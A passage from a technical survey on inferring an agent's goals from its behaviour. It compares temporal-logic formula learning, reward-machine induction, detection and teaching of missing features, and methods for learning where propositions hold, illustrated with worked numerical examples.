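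The 2019 paper also includes a case where nobody had written down the correct formula. An expert acting as mission commander judged whether each of 24 simulated air-combat exercises had met each of three objectives. The researchers worked with experts to reduce each exercise to eleven propositions, such as "assigned target hit". They then inferred a formula for each objective from 18 exercises at a time and tested it on the other six. The table gives the F1 scores, where 1 is perfect agreement with the expert.

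| Objective | Inferred formula (prior 2) | Recurrent neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gain and maintain air superiority | 0.674 | 0.533 |
| Destroy the target in the time window | 0.712 | 0.533 |
| Lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft | 0.877 | 0.481 |

The third objective, which is nearly identical to one of the eleven propositions, has the highest score, and "air superiority", which has no proposition of its own, has the lowest. With only 24 exercises this is merely suggestive, but it is what one would expect if the vocabulary limits accuracy. Even for the third objective, the formula inferred from all 24 exercises included unnecessary requirements, such as shooting down 75% of the enemy fighters, because these often accompanied success.

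### Comparing a formula with random behavior

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) uses a different measure of how much a formula explains. Its robot moves on a grid with colored tiles and has four propositions: red (lava), yellow (a recharging station), blue (water) and brown (a place to dry off). It is already given the rules that it must reach yellow and never touch red. Five demonstrations are meant to teach it one more rule, not to recharge while wet.

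A small grammar combines the four colors using the operators "always so far", "at least once so far" and "since", which all refer to the past. Removing the trivially false formulas leaves 930 candidates. Some describe quite different tasks, such as getting wet before entering lava.

To score a formula, let p be the share of the n demonstrations that satisfy it, and q the probability that a robot moving at random would satisfy it. Many distributions over trajectories have a success rate of p. The principle of maximum entropy selects the one that assumes the least beyond that rate. Under this distribution, a trajectory that satisfies the formula is p/q times as likely as it would be under random moves, and one that violates it is (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as likely. Multiplying these factors over all the demonstrations and taking the logarithm gives the score:

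n × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The method excludes formulas that the demonstrator satisfies less often than a random robot would.

If all five demonstrations satisfy a formula, the score reduces to 5 ln(1/q), which corresponds to a weight of (1/q)⁵. A formula that random moves satisfy half the time gets a weight of 2⁵ = 32, while one they satisfy a tenth of the time gets 10⁵ = 100,000. The weight Shah and colleagues use, 2^N per demonstration, is the special case where p = 1 and q = 1/2^N, which treats each clause as an independent coin toss. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues instead compute q from the grid, so a clause that is hard to violate adds almost nothing to the weight. This requires the observer to know how the environment works, and computing q exactly is intractable in general.

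They use logical implication to reduce the number of such computations. If formula A implies formula B, and the same demonstrations satisfy both, then A has the smaller q and scores at least as high, so the algorithm can skip B. It computed q for 172 of the 930 candidates, took about 95 seconds, and returned exactly the rule about recharging while wet. The test used one grid with one rule to find, which the grammar could express.

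Later work on reward machines also takes the propositions as given. Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022), in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume "a relevant set of propositions" and its labeling function. They infer a machine's nodes from expert trajectories in the office gridworld, then fit a weight for each proposition at each node. Their method learned four multi-stage tasks on which two standard methods without a machine failed.

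### What the posterior does when the truth is missing

The sum in Bayes' rule covers only the formulas the observer can write, so their posterior probabilities add up to one even if the true goal is not among them.

Suppose an agent in the office gridworld is trying to reach a printer, but the list has no proposition for the printer. The observer considers three formulas and initially assigns them equal probability. In ten runs, the agent happens to pass the mail room three times, the coffee machine twice and the office once on its way to the printer. The simpler of the two likelihoods from Shah and colleagues gives each run a factor of 1 − ε if it satisfies the formula and ε if it doesn't. With ε = 0.1, the result is as follows.

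| Formula | Runs that satisfy it | Likelihood | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| eventually mail | 3 of 10 | 0.9³ × 0.1⁷ = 7.29 × 10⁻⁸ | 89.0% |
| eventually coffee | 2 of 10 | 0.9² × 0.1⁸ = 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.9% |
| eventually office | 1 of 10 | 0.9 × 0.1⁹ = 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1% |

The observer assigns 89% probability to a formula that seven of the ten runs violate. More data makes this worse, since after 100 runs in the same proportions, the odds of "mail" over "coffee" rise from 9 to 1 to about 3.5 billion to 1.

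*Eventually printer* would have fitted all ten runs, with a likelihood of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is 4.8 million times the likelihood of *eventually mail*. The likelihoods of all three candidate formulas are tiny, which is a sign that something is wrong, but the posterior doesn't show this because Bayes' rule divides by their sum.

The score from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues gives a less decisive result here. If a random walker would pass each of the three places in one run out of ten, the posterior probabilities are about 64%, 22% and 14%. They differ from the first calculation's because this method estimates the demonstrator's success rate from the runs, whereas the first calculation assumed that a run satisfies the true formula 90% of the time. After 100 runs, the probability of "mail" rises above 99.99%. But the method also estimates p = 0.3, so an observer can ask why an agent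 that wants to reach the mail room should fail so often.

### Inferring that a feature is missing

Researchers who study how robots learn from people have devised a test for that question. They mostly work with features, which are numbers computed from the state, such as the distance from a cup to the table. A proposition is a feature whose only values are 0 and 1. The robot assumes that the person wants to minimize a cost, which is a weighted sum of hand-written features, and infers the weights from what the person does.

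Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, start from a standard model of imperfect people. If θ is the vector of weights and Φ(x) is the vector of feature totals along a trajectory x, the person chooses x with probability

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β θ·Φ(x′))

The sum runs over the alternative trajectories x′, or becomes an integral if they form a continuum. At β = 0 the person moves at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to minimizing the cost. Researchers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues infer it along with the weights θ, and interpret it as the robot's confidence that its features can explain the person's behavior. They restrict θ to length 1 because doubling θ and halving β would otherwise give identical predictions.

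If some weights explain the behavior well, the posterior concentrates on them at a high β. If none do, it spreads across all the weights at the lowest values of β. The robot can therefore signal a poor fit when the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ.

In a test of this, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had three features: efficiency of motion, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When they were told to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the right weights. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the posterior was nearly flat and confidence was at its lowest.

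People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it moves. For a push u, Bobu and colleagues calculate the smallest push u* that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, and estimate

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is a constant for how much people mind the effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, so u is close to u* and β̂ is large. Someone who is turning the cup upright may lower it by accident, but that would be a wasteful way of lowering a cup, so β̂ is small. In single pushes from 12 more people, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017).

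Another 12 participants corrected the robot while it was learning. When it lacked the relevant feature, estimating β led to significantly better final behavior than fixing β (p = 0.001), and participants reported less unintended learning. The two methods performed alike when the robot had the feature. But participants were not significantly more likely to say that the robot did the task as they wanted when it estimated β. This is expected, since a robot with low confidence ignores the push and doesn't learn what the person wanted.

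The test can fail in both directions. In one variant, the people again kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position, and some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop. From one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. For the same reason, the test would not reveal a missing *coin* proposition in the CoinRun training levels.

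A poor fit may have causes other than a missing feature. When people were told to keep the cup close to the table, most of them lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the distance at every point of the path, so the ideal path drops to the table at once and then slides along it. Although the robot had the right feature, each demonstration therefore looked like a noisy attempt at something, and the goal became clear only from all 12 together. An agent's lack of skill can also cause a poor fit. Even the best coin-seeking agent in CoinRun often missed the coin, so a formula that fits only some of an agent's runs may still describe its goal.

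Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their robot may mistake a missing feature for slight noise in what the person does. More varied input helps, because the robot's features may explain any one action but not all of them together. The researchers also told participants what to correct, so they could measure how β̂ is distributed when a feature is missing and when it isn't. An observer who doesn't know a trained agent's goal has no such examples for setting the threshold.

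### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that knows a feature is missing still has to learn what the feature is. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) propose that the robot ask only about the missing feature. They argue that learning a reward directly from the robot's raw state, using complete demonstrations of the task, generalizes poorly far from the demonstrations.

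When a correction produces a β̂ below the threshold, the robot requests "feature traces". To teach the robot to stay away from a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop, where the feature's value is highest, and moves it away until the distance seems comfortable. The person repeats this from different heights and in different directions.

A neural network then learns a function φ from raw states to numbers between 0 and 1. Since the feature should fall along each trace, any two states in a trace form a training example in which the earlier one should have the higher value. The model tolerates mistakes by treating each comparison as a matter of probability:

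P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Further examples encode that all the starting points have about the same value as each other, as do all the end points. Ten traces of 21 states each yield 2,100 comparisons within traces and 90 between them, so a few minutes of guiding an arm can provide a fair amount of data. The robot adds φ to its features with a weight of zero, then adjusts the weight using the correction that it couldn't explain.

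Bobu and colleagues taught a seven-joint arm six features this way, including the distance to a table, keeping a cup upright, and a person's personal space, which extends further in front than to the sides. An expert recorded 20 traces for each of four features and 40 for each of the two harder ones. The researchers tested the learned features on 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. They report that the method recovers rewards that generalize better than those learned from full demonstrations, and that it needs less human input. The evidence comes from the physical arm and a user study in simulation.

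This is the best-developed answer to the problem of a missing predicate, because the robot ends up with a feature that its designers never wrote. The method still depends on a lower-level vocabulary. The raw state consisted of 27 numbers for the positions of the objects and the robot's joints, and the orientation of the robot's hand. If it had not included the laptop's position, the robot could not have learned to avoid laptops in general from any number of traces. The researchers also had to train each feature on positions alone or on orientations alone, because the network otherwise picked up accidental correlations between the two.

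*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn from demonstrations before they start work. The person teaches each feature separately with traces and then teaches how the features combine. This requires the person to know which features to teach.

Both versions rely on a teacher who knows the goal. Bobu and colleagues say it is fair to assume that people who correct a robot know what they are trying to correct. The CoinRun agent can't provide traces of whatever goal it has. An observer could provide them by ordering screenshots from near the coin to far from it, but would first have to think of the coin.

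### Would a longer list help?

An observer who can't ask the agent could try to avoid the problem by listing far more propositions than seem necessary. This may take less computation than the number of possible machines in the CoinRun section suggests, because practical algorithms don't check every machine.

Ardon, Parac and colleagues (2025), in *FORM*, give figures for one such algorithm. It describes a reward machine as a selection from a set of candidate rules, each of which makes an arrow between two nodes depend on one proposition being true or false. With |U| nodes, including one for success and one for failure, at most k alternative arrows between any two nodes, and |P| propositions, the number of candidate rules is

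(|U| − 2) × (|U| − 1) × k × 2|P|

The number of candidate rules grows in proportion to the vocabulary and roughly with the square of the number of nodes. For "coffee, then office, without breaking a decoration", which needs four nodes, the office's eight propositions give 96 candidate rules when k = 1, and sixteen propositions would give 192. Since a machine is a selection from these rules, doubling the vocabulary squares the number of possible selections, from 2⁹⁶ to 2¹⁹².

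The reported running times suggest that the size of the machine is the main obstacle. The tests used a grid with numbered, colored checkpoints. In the hardest task, the agent had to visit any blue checkpoint, then all the yellow ones, then number 7, and then the goal. An ordinary method, with one proposition per checkpoint, failed to find the correct machine within the one-hour limit. Ardon and colleagues attribute this failure to the machine's size. They didn't vary the vocabulary while holding the task fixed, so their results don't isolate the effect of extra propositions.

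They address this by using predicates about objects. A first-order reward machine can have an arrow labeled "for all x, if x is yellow, the agent has visited x". An ordinary machine needs a separate node for every set of yellow checkpoints the agent might have visited so far, so two checkpoints need 4 nodes and six need 64. The first-order version needs one node and one arrow for any number of checkpoints.

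| Task | Ordinary reward machine | First-order reward machine |
|---|---|---|
| All yellow, then the goal | 16.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Any green except number 12, then the goal, avoiding lava | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
| Any blue, all yellow, number 7, then the goal | none within 1 hour | 12.8 s |

In the second task, the two machines have the same number of nodes, and the advantage almost disappears. A machine learned with two yellow checkpoints also worked on grids with four and six. The algorithm compiles its list of predicates from the labels it encounters, so nobody has to write one by hand. But the labeling function still has to output that a checkpoint is yellow. If it output only the numbers, the algorithm could not generalize over color.

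Computing time is therefore a weaker objection to long lists than it seems from the raw counts. The sampler that Shah and colleagues use draws a fixed number of formulas, so it would not take longer with a longer list, but it would cover a smaller share of the space. A ninth piece on the dinner table raises the number of formulas under prior 2 from 202 million to 4.7 billion.

Accidental patterns are harder to deal with. Suppose someone places eight pieces five times, in a new random order each time. Each of the 28 pairs has a 1/16 chance of coming out in the same order every time, so on average 1.75 pairs will seem to follow an ordering rule by chance. With 16 pieces there are 120 pairs, and the average rises to 7.5. More demonstrations soon remove chance patterns, but not habits such as putting the fork down before the spoon.

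To guard against irrelevant propositions, Ardon and colleagues' algorithm favors the machine with the fewest rules and revises the machine whenever a new run contradicts it. In earlier work they build on, some of the same researchers proved that this process finds the correct machine after finitely many counterexamples if that machine is in the hypothesis space. But the counterexamples come from an agent that explores freely and is told whether each run achieved the goal. Someone who only watches another agent has no such signal. Favoring few rules can also discard a real constraint that the agent never came close to breaking.

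A longer list is less likely to omit the true proposition, but it also weakens the test for missing features. Bobu and colleagues point out that a more expressive set of hypotheses is more likely to contain one that fits a given action reasonably well, even if none of them describes what the person wants. The observer then needs many more actions, and more varied ones, before the fit becomes visibly poor.

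## Learning the regions in which propositions hold

Someone who has listed the propositions must still specify where each one holds. Shah and colleagues, for example, had to decide how far a fork on the dinner table could lie from its proper place and still count as set. An observer of somebody else's agent may have no good way to choose such a number. The observer can instead fix the form of each proposition and learn its numbers from the agent's behavior.

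### Templates with blanks

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, is suited to learning these regions. Its propositions are inequalities about measured quantities, such as "speed ≤ 20", and its temporal operators carry time limits, such as "within six seconds". In 2011, Asarin and colleagues allowed unknown parameters in place of the constants. In *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015), a parameter can appear in an inequality, g(y) ≤ θ, or in a time limit. A formula with parameters is a template for all the formulas that share its structure.

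STL also has a measure, called robustness, of how clearly a recorded run satisfies a formula. For "speed ≤ α", robustness is α minus the speed. "Always" takes the lowest robustness in its time window, and "eventually" takes the highest. The run satisfies the formula if the result is at least zero.

It may seem natural to fill in a template with the values that give the highest robustness. Jha, Tiwari and colleagues (2017), in *TeLEx*, show that this fails when all the recorded runs are successful ones. In their example, a car slows to a speed of 8 while turning, and the template is "within six seconds of starting a turn, the speed falls to α or less". Robustness is 0 for α = 8, 2 for α = 10 and 992 for α = 1000, so the method would choose the largest α allowed, which is almost no description of the driving at all. Their tool, also called TeLEx, maximizes tightness instead. For an inequality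 with robustness r, tightness is

1 / (r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r)

where β controls how sharply the function peaks. With β = 20, the car example gives these values:

| α | Robustness r | Tightness |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | −0.1 | −0.97 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 8.15 | 0.15 | 4.14 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 1000 | 992 | 0.001 |

The best α is now slightly above 8, and it moves closer to 8 as β grows. The tool tends to select long time windows for "always" and short ones for "eventually".

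Jha and colleagues applied TeLEx to 221 seconds of recorded driving near San Francisco. Given the template "whenever the steering angle is beyond 0.2 in either direction, the speed is at most a", TeLEx found a = 22.01 in under nine seconds. The researchers had chosen the variables, the formula's structure and the threshold of 0.2, so TeLEx learned only the value of a.

A tight description of behavior may have little to do with the agent's goal. In another test, two simulated agents patrolled a 10-by-10 grid, and each headed for the intruder closest to it. TeLEx produced a formula stating that the agents always stayed at least 4.998 apart. This distance was a side effect of the rule they followed and of there never being more than two intruders, and nobody had programmed the agents to keep it. An observer who mistook the formula for a goal would conclude that the agents were trying to avoid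 each other.

The template also limits what TeLEx can find. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) ran TeLEx on 20 trajectories through a corridor, ten on each side of an obstacle, using three templates that had to be written by hand. The first bounded only the x-coordinate, the second bounded x and y, and the third allowed one box before a certain time step and another after it. A single box that contains paths on both sides of an obstacle also contains at least part of the obstacle, so neither of the first two templates could express the rule that the trajectories obeyed.

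Some methods get the formula's structure from elsewhere. In a longer paper on the same tool, Jha, Tiwari and colleagues (2019) added a procedure that builds a formula from smaller ones. *Video2STL* (2026) takes its specifications from a vision-language model (a program trained on images and text) and fits the parameter ranges to experts' locomotion trajectories.

### Using detours to locate a region

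To separate goals from side effects, an observer needs some assumption about why the agent moves as it does. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, assume that the demonstrator satisfies an LTL formula at low cost, for example by taking a short path. If the demonstrator takes a detour, something in the formula should explain it. Their method learns both the formula and the regions where its propositions hold, and allows for some uncertainty about the cost function.

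Each proposition pᵢ is an inequality with unknown parameters. It holds in state x when

gᵢ(ηᵢ(x), θᵢ) ≤ 0

The feature map ηᵢ turns the raw state into the quantities the proposition is about. For a robot arm, it might turn joint angles into the hand's position. The function gᵢ sets the family of shapes, such as boxes, and θᵢ contains the numbers that pick out one shape, such as the positions of a box's edges. The designers supply ηᵢ and gᵢ, and the algorithm looks for θᵢ.

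The search relies on the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for whether a solution is locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it. Let c(z) be the cost of a path z that must satisfy constraints hₖ(z) ≤ 0. If z is locally optimal then, under mild technical assumptions, there are numbers λₖ ≥ 0, called multipliers, such that

∇c(z) + Σ λₖ ∇hₖ(z) = 0 and λₖ hₖ(z) = 0 for every k.

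The first equation requires the constraints to block any small change to the path that would lower the cost. The second gives a multiplier of zero to every constraint that the path doesn't touch. Engineers normally know the constraints and look for the path, but Chou and colleagues start with the path and look for constraints and multipliers that satisfy the equations.

For example, suppose a drone starts at height 1, moves forward one unit at each step, and must return to height 1 after two steps. It can choose only its height y at the middle step. If the cost is the sum of the squared changes in height, then c = 2(y − 1)², which is smallest when the drone flies level. In the demonstration, the drone rises to y = 2. The slope of the cost there is 4(y − 1) = 4, so flying lower would have reduced the cost, and something must have prevented the drone from doing so.

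Suppose the formula is *eventually p*, where p holds in a box. If the box contains the starting point, the drone satisfies the formula without climbing, and the slope of 4 remains unexplained. If the box is at the middle position and its lower edge is at height b, the drone must satisfy b − y ≤ 0. This constraint has slope −1, so the first KKT equation becomes 4 − λ = 0, and λ = 4. Because λ isn't zero, the second equation requires b = y = 2. We can therefore locate the lower edge exactly from the detour, but we learn only that the upper edge is at height 2 or above. To deal with such gaps, Chou and colleagues work out which points must lie in a region under every choice of parameters that fits the demonstrations.

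A small box around the start, middle or end of this path makes *eventually p* true, and all three boxes can be equally tight, so TeLEx doesn't favor the middle. Chou and colleagues found this difficulty when they compared the methods on a toy problem in which a demonstrator left the straight line to a goal to visit a region. They gave both methods the structure of the formula. Different runs of TeLEx produced different regions along the path, while the KKT conditions identified the one that explained the detour. The comparison covers only one small problem, in which the demonstrator did minimize path length, and TeLEx is designed for systems about which the observer can't assume that much.

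### Rejecting formulas that are too weak

The drone calculation assumed the formula *eventually p*. When the formula's structure is also unknown, Chou and colleagues' algorithm generates candidate formulas, starting with short ones, and looks for regions under which every demonstration satisfies both the formula and the KKT conditions. They also require spec-optimality, which excludes formulas under which the demonstrator did unnecessary work. Roughly, if the formula would still be true without a proposition holding at some step, then dropping the requirement that it hold there must not make a more efficient path available nearby.

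These tests are local, so a formula can pass them while leaving out part of the task. The algorithm therefore plans its own path for each candidate formula. If that path satisfies the formula at a lower cost than the demonstration, the formula is too weak, because otherwise the demonstrator should have taken that path. The algorithm then rejects the formula and proposes another. For imperfect demonstrators, the new path's cost must be lower by a set margin.

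For example, suppose a robot in a straight corridor has to fetch a mug, take it to a coffee machine and then go to a goal. It starts at 0, with the mug at 1, the machine at 2 and the goal at 3. The candidate "visit all three in any order" requires a path of length 3, which is also the length of the demonstration, so the algorithm does not reject it. If the machine and the goal swap places, the demonstrator has to walk to 3 and back to 2, a path of length 4. A path of length 3 would still visit all three places, so the algorithm rejects the candidate.

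Chou and colleagues ran a two-dimensional version of this task with obstacles and gave the algorithm the correct regions. It recovered the full order of the stages from demonstrations in two environments, but not from a demonstration in only the first. In that environment, the optimal way to do the task was also the optimal way to do an easier one.

They also prove that the algorithm returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations. The proof assumes that the demonstrations are locally optimal, that the planner always finds a lower-cost path when one exists, and that the algorithm can represent the true formula and regions. An observer of an unfamiliar agent can't check the last assumption. Even when it holds, the shortest consistent formula need not be the true one, as the mug task shows.

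### The arm and the quadrotor

The researchers gave the algorithm different amounts of help in the two largest experiments. In the first, a simulated seven-joint arm had to fill a cup, grasp it and deliver it, without tilting it after the grasp. The vocabulary contained two distractors, which are propositions irrelevant to the task. From two demonstrations, the algorithm went through three candidate formulas before it reached the right one, and each iteration took about 30 minutes. But the researchers had supplied near-correct regions, with a margin of 0.05. The experiment therefore tests whether the algorithm can work out how known propositions combine, much as the Bayesian method did for the dinner table, and provides little evidence about whether it can find regions from scratch.

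In one experiment, a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, had to visit several regions while avoiding a building. The algorithm learned both the formula and the regions from four demonstrations in 44 minutes. The algorithm started with the constraints that every region was a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes and that the building touched the ground.

Chou and colleagues also ran the quadrotor experiment with fewer demonstrations. With only one demonstration, the algorithm swapped two propositions and gave the obstacle label to a region that the quadrotor was supposed to visit. With two or more, it found the true formula.

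The one-choice drone shows how such an exchange can happen. Its rise from height 1 to height 2 could be explained by a region it had to visit that starts at height 2, or by a building it had to avoid that reaches from the ground up to height 2. In the second case the formula is *always not p*, and the drone has to stay at or above the roof, whose height is t. The constraint is t − y ≤ 0, which has the same slope as before, so the multiplier is again 4 and t = 2. Searching for a better path doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because the optimal height is exactly 2 under either formula. The demonstration therefore locates an edge at height 2 but doesn't show which side of it the proposition holds on.

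A second flight can show whether the drone has to visit a region or only clear the building. Suppose that the drone starts and ends at height 4, and that the region, if there is one, extends from height 2 to height 3. The drone will dip to height 3 if it has to visit the region and fly level if it only has to clear the building. A second flight at height 1 would not have distinguished these cases, so the demonstrations have to approach the region differently.

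Chou and colleagues explain in an appendix that the confusion also disappears if someone labels which propositions hold at each step of the demonstrations. But the algorithm was supposed to find those labels itself. A similar trade-off arises when neural networks learn the meanings of symbols from rewards.

The number of propositions, the feature map and the family of shapes are fixed in all these experiments. If the quadrotor had also been avoiding a second building, an algorithm with one proposition too few would have had to fit the extra detours using the regions it had. If the quadrotor had been avoiding places with poor radio reception and the feature map returned only its position, the algorithm could at best have drawn a box around those places, which would be useless in another city. The method also needs a model of how the quadrotor moves and an approximate cost function, because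 it has to plan lower-cost paths.

The assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal fits skilled people better than it fits some trained agents. The CoinRun agent that kept jumping against a wall was not taking the most efficient path to any goal. A method that explains every inefficient movement by a constraint could easily infer a constraint that doesn't exist when the agent only lacks skill.

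### Conditions on the observation instead of labels

Krug and Neider don't need a near-optimal demonstrator, because their learner explores the environment itself and sees the reward at every step. They replace the labels of a reward machine with conditions on the raw observation. On the arrow where an ordinary reward machine might have *left office*, their symbolic reward machine has a formula such as

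5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6

where x and y are the agent's coordinates. In general, the conditions are formulas of linear real arithmetic, that is, inequalities between weighted sums of the observed numbers, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Whatever the agent observes, exactly one arrow out of the current node has to apply.

The learning algorithm, LSRM, uses a logic solver to look for the smallest machine that fits the observed rewards, as Xu and colleagues did for ordinary reward machines. Its two versions differ in what the user provides.

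In the first version, the user supplies a list of complete conditions, and the solver decides which to put on which arrows. This is close to supplying a labeling function. Krug and Neider point out that if each condition had a name and a labeling function reported which names apply, the result would be an ordinary reward machine. When they gave the finished machine to two learning algorithms, each in a different form, the agents performed identically.

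In the second version, the user supplies only a template. Krug and Neider use as their template a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for every observed variable, or the negation of a box. The solver chooses the limits along with the structure of the machine. Boxes may overlap, which could make two arrows apply at once, so the algorithm makes each condition mean "inside this box and outside all the others at this node". Krug and Neider set the number of boxes per node by hand. The algorithm could instead increase that number during the search, but this would take longer.

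They tested both versions in an office of 15 by 11 units, once as a grid and once with continuous coordinates. In one task, the agent had to visit the left inner office, then the right inner office, and then return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10.

| | Complete conditions supplied | Box template supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior in the grid | optimal | optimal |
| Behavior with continuous coordinates | good, not optimal | good, not optimal |
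| Machine learned in the grid | equivalent to the true one | equivalent to the true one |
| Machine learned with continuous coordinates | equivalent to the true one | box edges slightly off |

A learned machine is equivalent to the true one if it gives the same rewards on every trajectory that can occur. With complete conditions, the learned machines had one node fewer than the true machine but were still equivalent, because an episode ends as soon as the agent earns the last reward. With continuous coordinates, the agents behaved imperfectly because they used neural networks to estimate the value of their actions. Agents that received the true machine from the start were not quite optimal either.

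The box edges are off by at most about 0.002 units. Some error is unavoidable after finite exploration, because the rewards only narrow each edge down to somewhere between the nearest rewarded and unrewarded positions the agent has visited. This error doesn't matter in the grid, where an edge at 4.3 and an edge at 4.9 both separate column 4 from column 5.

A second environment contained a car in a valley between two mountains. The car had to climb the right-hand mountain, return to the middle and almost stop, then climb the left-hand one. The observation included the car's velocity, so a box could represent "in the middle and almost stopped" without anyone defining a proposition for it. The results were again good but not optimal.

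Other methods leave more for the user to write. In a 2022 method by Zhou and Li, who also call their machines symbolic reward machines, the user writes the entire machine but leaves holes for an algorithm to fill with values. Krug and Neider note that a condition in the first-order reward machines of Ardon and colleagues can require x to be in a certain range only if someone has specified that range beforehand.

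Krug and Neider prove that both versions of LSRM converge to an equivalent machine if the agent sees every sequence of states infinitely often and the supplied formulas or templates can express the true conditions on the arrows. The box template can express these conditions in an environment with coordinates and rectangular rooms, but it may not be able to in other environments.

### What a box cannot describe

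Without a labeling function, the designer doesn't have to define "left office" as a proposition, but still has to choose which variables the observations include and which template the conditions follow. In CoinRun, if the observations included only the character's coordinates, no formula could refer to the coin, and the observer would be no better off than with the vocabulary {end}.

Adding the coin's coordinates to the observation makes the goal expressible in linear arithmetic. The character touches the coin when the differences between their coordinates are small, for example when

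−½ ≤ x_character − x_coin ≤ ½

and likewise for y. A user who supplies complete conditions could include this one. The box template can't produce it, because of a general property of boxes. If a box contains two observations, it also contains every mixture that takes each number from one observation or the other. A box that contains "character at 3, coin at 3" and "character at 8, coin at 8" therefore also contains "character at 3, coin at 8", where the two aren't touching. The algorithm could use a separate box for each place where the coin might be, but it would then have to see the coin in all of those places.

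The predicates in *ILCL* (2025), a method that learns temporal constraints from demonstrations, have a similar limitation. Each compares a single element of the state with a learned threshold. A formula can combine several predicates, but it can only approximate a relation between two elements unless the designer adds their difference to the state as another element. Krug and Neider say that in principle any formula can serve as a template, so a user could write one for differences, but the user would first have to suspect that the distance between the character and something else matters.

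Pixels make the problem much worse. A box in the office has four limits, two for each coordinate. A color image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, so a box has 24,576 limits. A faster solver would not be enough, because here too a box that contains two points also contains mixtures of them. Suppose two images are identical except that the coin is on the left in the first and on the right in the second. Any box that contains both also contains the image that combines the left side of the second with the right side of the first, which has no coin. So no box of pixel values can represent the proposition "there is a coin on the screen".

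Coordinates avoid this because each number keeps the same meaning across observations, whereas a given pixel may show the coin in one image and the sky in another. Chou and colleagues' feature map could turn each image into the positions of the character and the coin, so that their method or a template of differences would have only a few numbers to fit. But such a map contains a coin detector, and whoever builds it has already guessed that the coin might matter.

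## Recovering labels from an agent's behavior alone

An observer without a coin detector can number the environment's states, with no coordinates or pixels attached, and work out which ones the agent treats alike. Shehab and colleagues did this in 2026 with a method that uses how the environment responds to actions and how the agent acts after each history of states, but no rewards, labels or machine nodes. The method extends their 2025 one, which was given the labels.

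### Inferring the machine when the labels are known

Both papers use a patrol task on a 4-by-4 grid. Each cell belongs to one of four rooms, A, B, C or D, and the agent has to visit the rooms in that order repeatedly. It sometimes slips into a neighboring cell. Every cell has exactly one label. This is not a restriction, because any set of propositions can count as a single label. The task's reward machine has four nodes, and the table gives the next node for each room the agent might be in.

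| Node before | In A | In B | In C | In D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (A is next) | u₁ | u₀ | u₀ | u₀ |
| u₁ (B is next) | u₁ | u₂ | u₁ | u₁ |
| u₂ (C is next) | u₂ | u₂ | u₃ | u₂ |
| u₃ (D is next) | u₃ | u₃ | u₃ | u₀ |

The agent chooses its actions from its cell and its node, but an observer can't see the node. Shehab and colleagues therefore describe the agent by the probability of each action a in each cell s after each label sequence σ. The two descriptions are related by

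π(a | s, σ) = π_prod(a | s, δ*(u₀, σ))

where δ*(u₀, σ) is the node the machine reaches after reading σ.

The central lemma generalizes the inference from the office example. If the agent's action probabilities in the same cell differ after two histories, those histories end in different nodes, because the equation above would make the probabilities equal if the node were the same. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of histories a negative example.

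A satisfiability solver then searches for a machine. The solver is a program that takes yes-or-no variables and conditions on them, and either finds values that meet all the conditions or reports that none exist. The variables specify which node each label leads to from each node, and every negative example adds the condition that its two histories end in different nodes. Like the algorithm from Xu and colleagues, this method returns the smallest machine that fits. An existing method for inverse reinforcement learning then finds rewards under which the observed behavior is optimal.

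For the patrol task, label sequences of up to six steps gave 168,341 negative examples and six solutions. All six are the true machine with its nodes renamed, since the initial node is fixed and the other three can swap names in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. The solver can also assume that the task is "non-stuttering", meaning that staying in a room for longer never changes the node again. With this assumption, the solver still recovered the true machine, but the negative examples fell to 7,264 and the solving time fell from about 7 seconds to 0.8.

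The lemma does not work in the other direction, since an agent may behave identically in two different nodes. In one of the 2025 examples, a robot stacks colored blocks and has to build configuration *a* and then *b*, without building *d* on the way. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 at every later step. If it builds *d*, it receives 0.2 at once and nothing afterwards. In both cases, its actions no longer affect its reward, so it moves at random. The solver found more than 1,000 machines that fit histories of up to eight steps when it was allowed four nodes, as in the true machine, but only one, up to renaming, when it was allowed three.

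A smaller machine can merge the two endings because it can give the difference in reward between them in advance. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total, so the machine can instead give a single reward of equal value on arrival. The observer can still learn from the rewards inferred in the second step, though not from the nodes, that the agent avoids *d*.

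### Policy-equivalent goals

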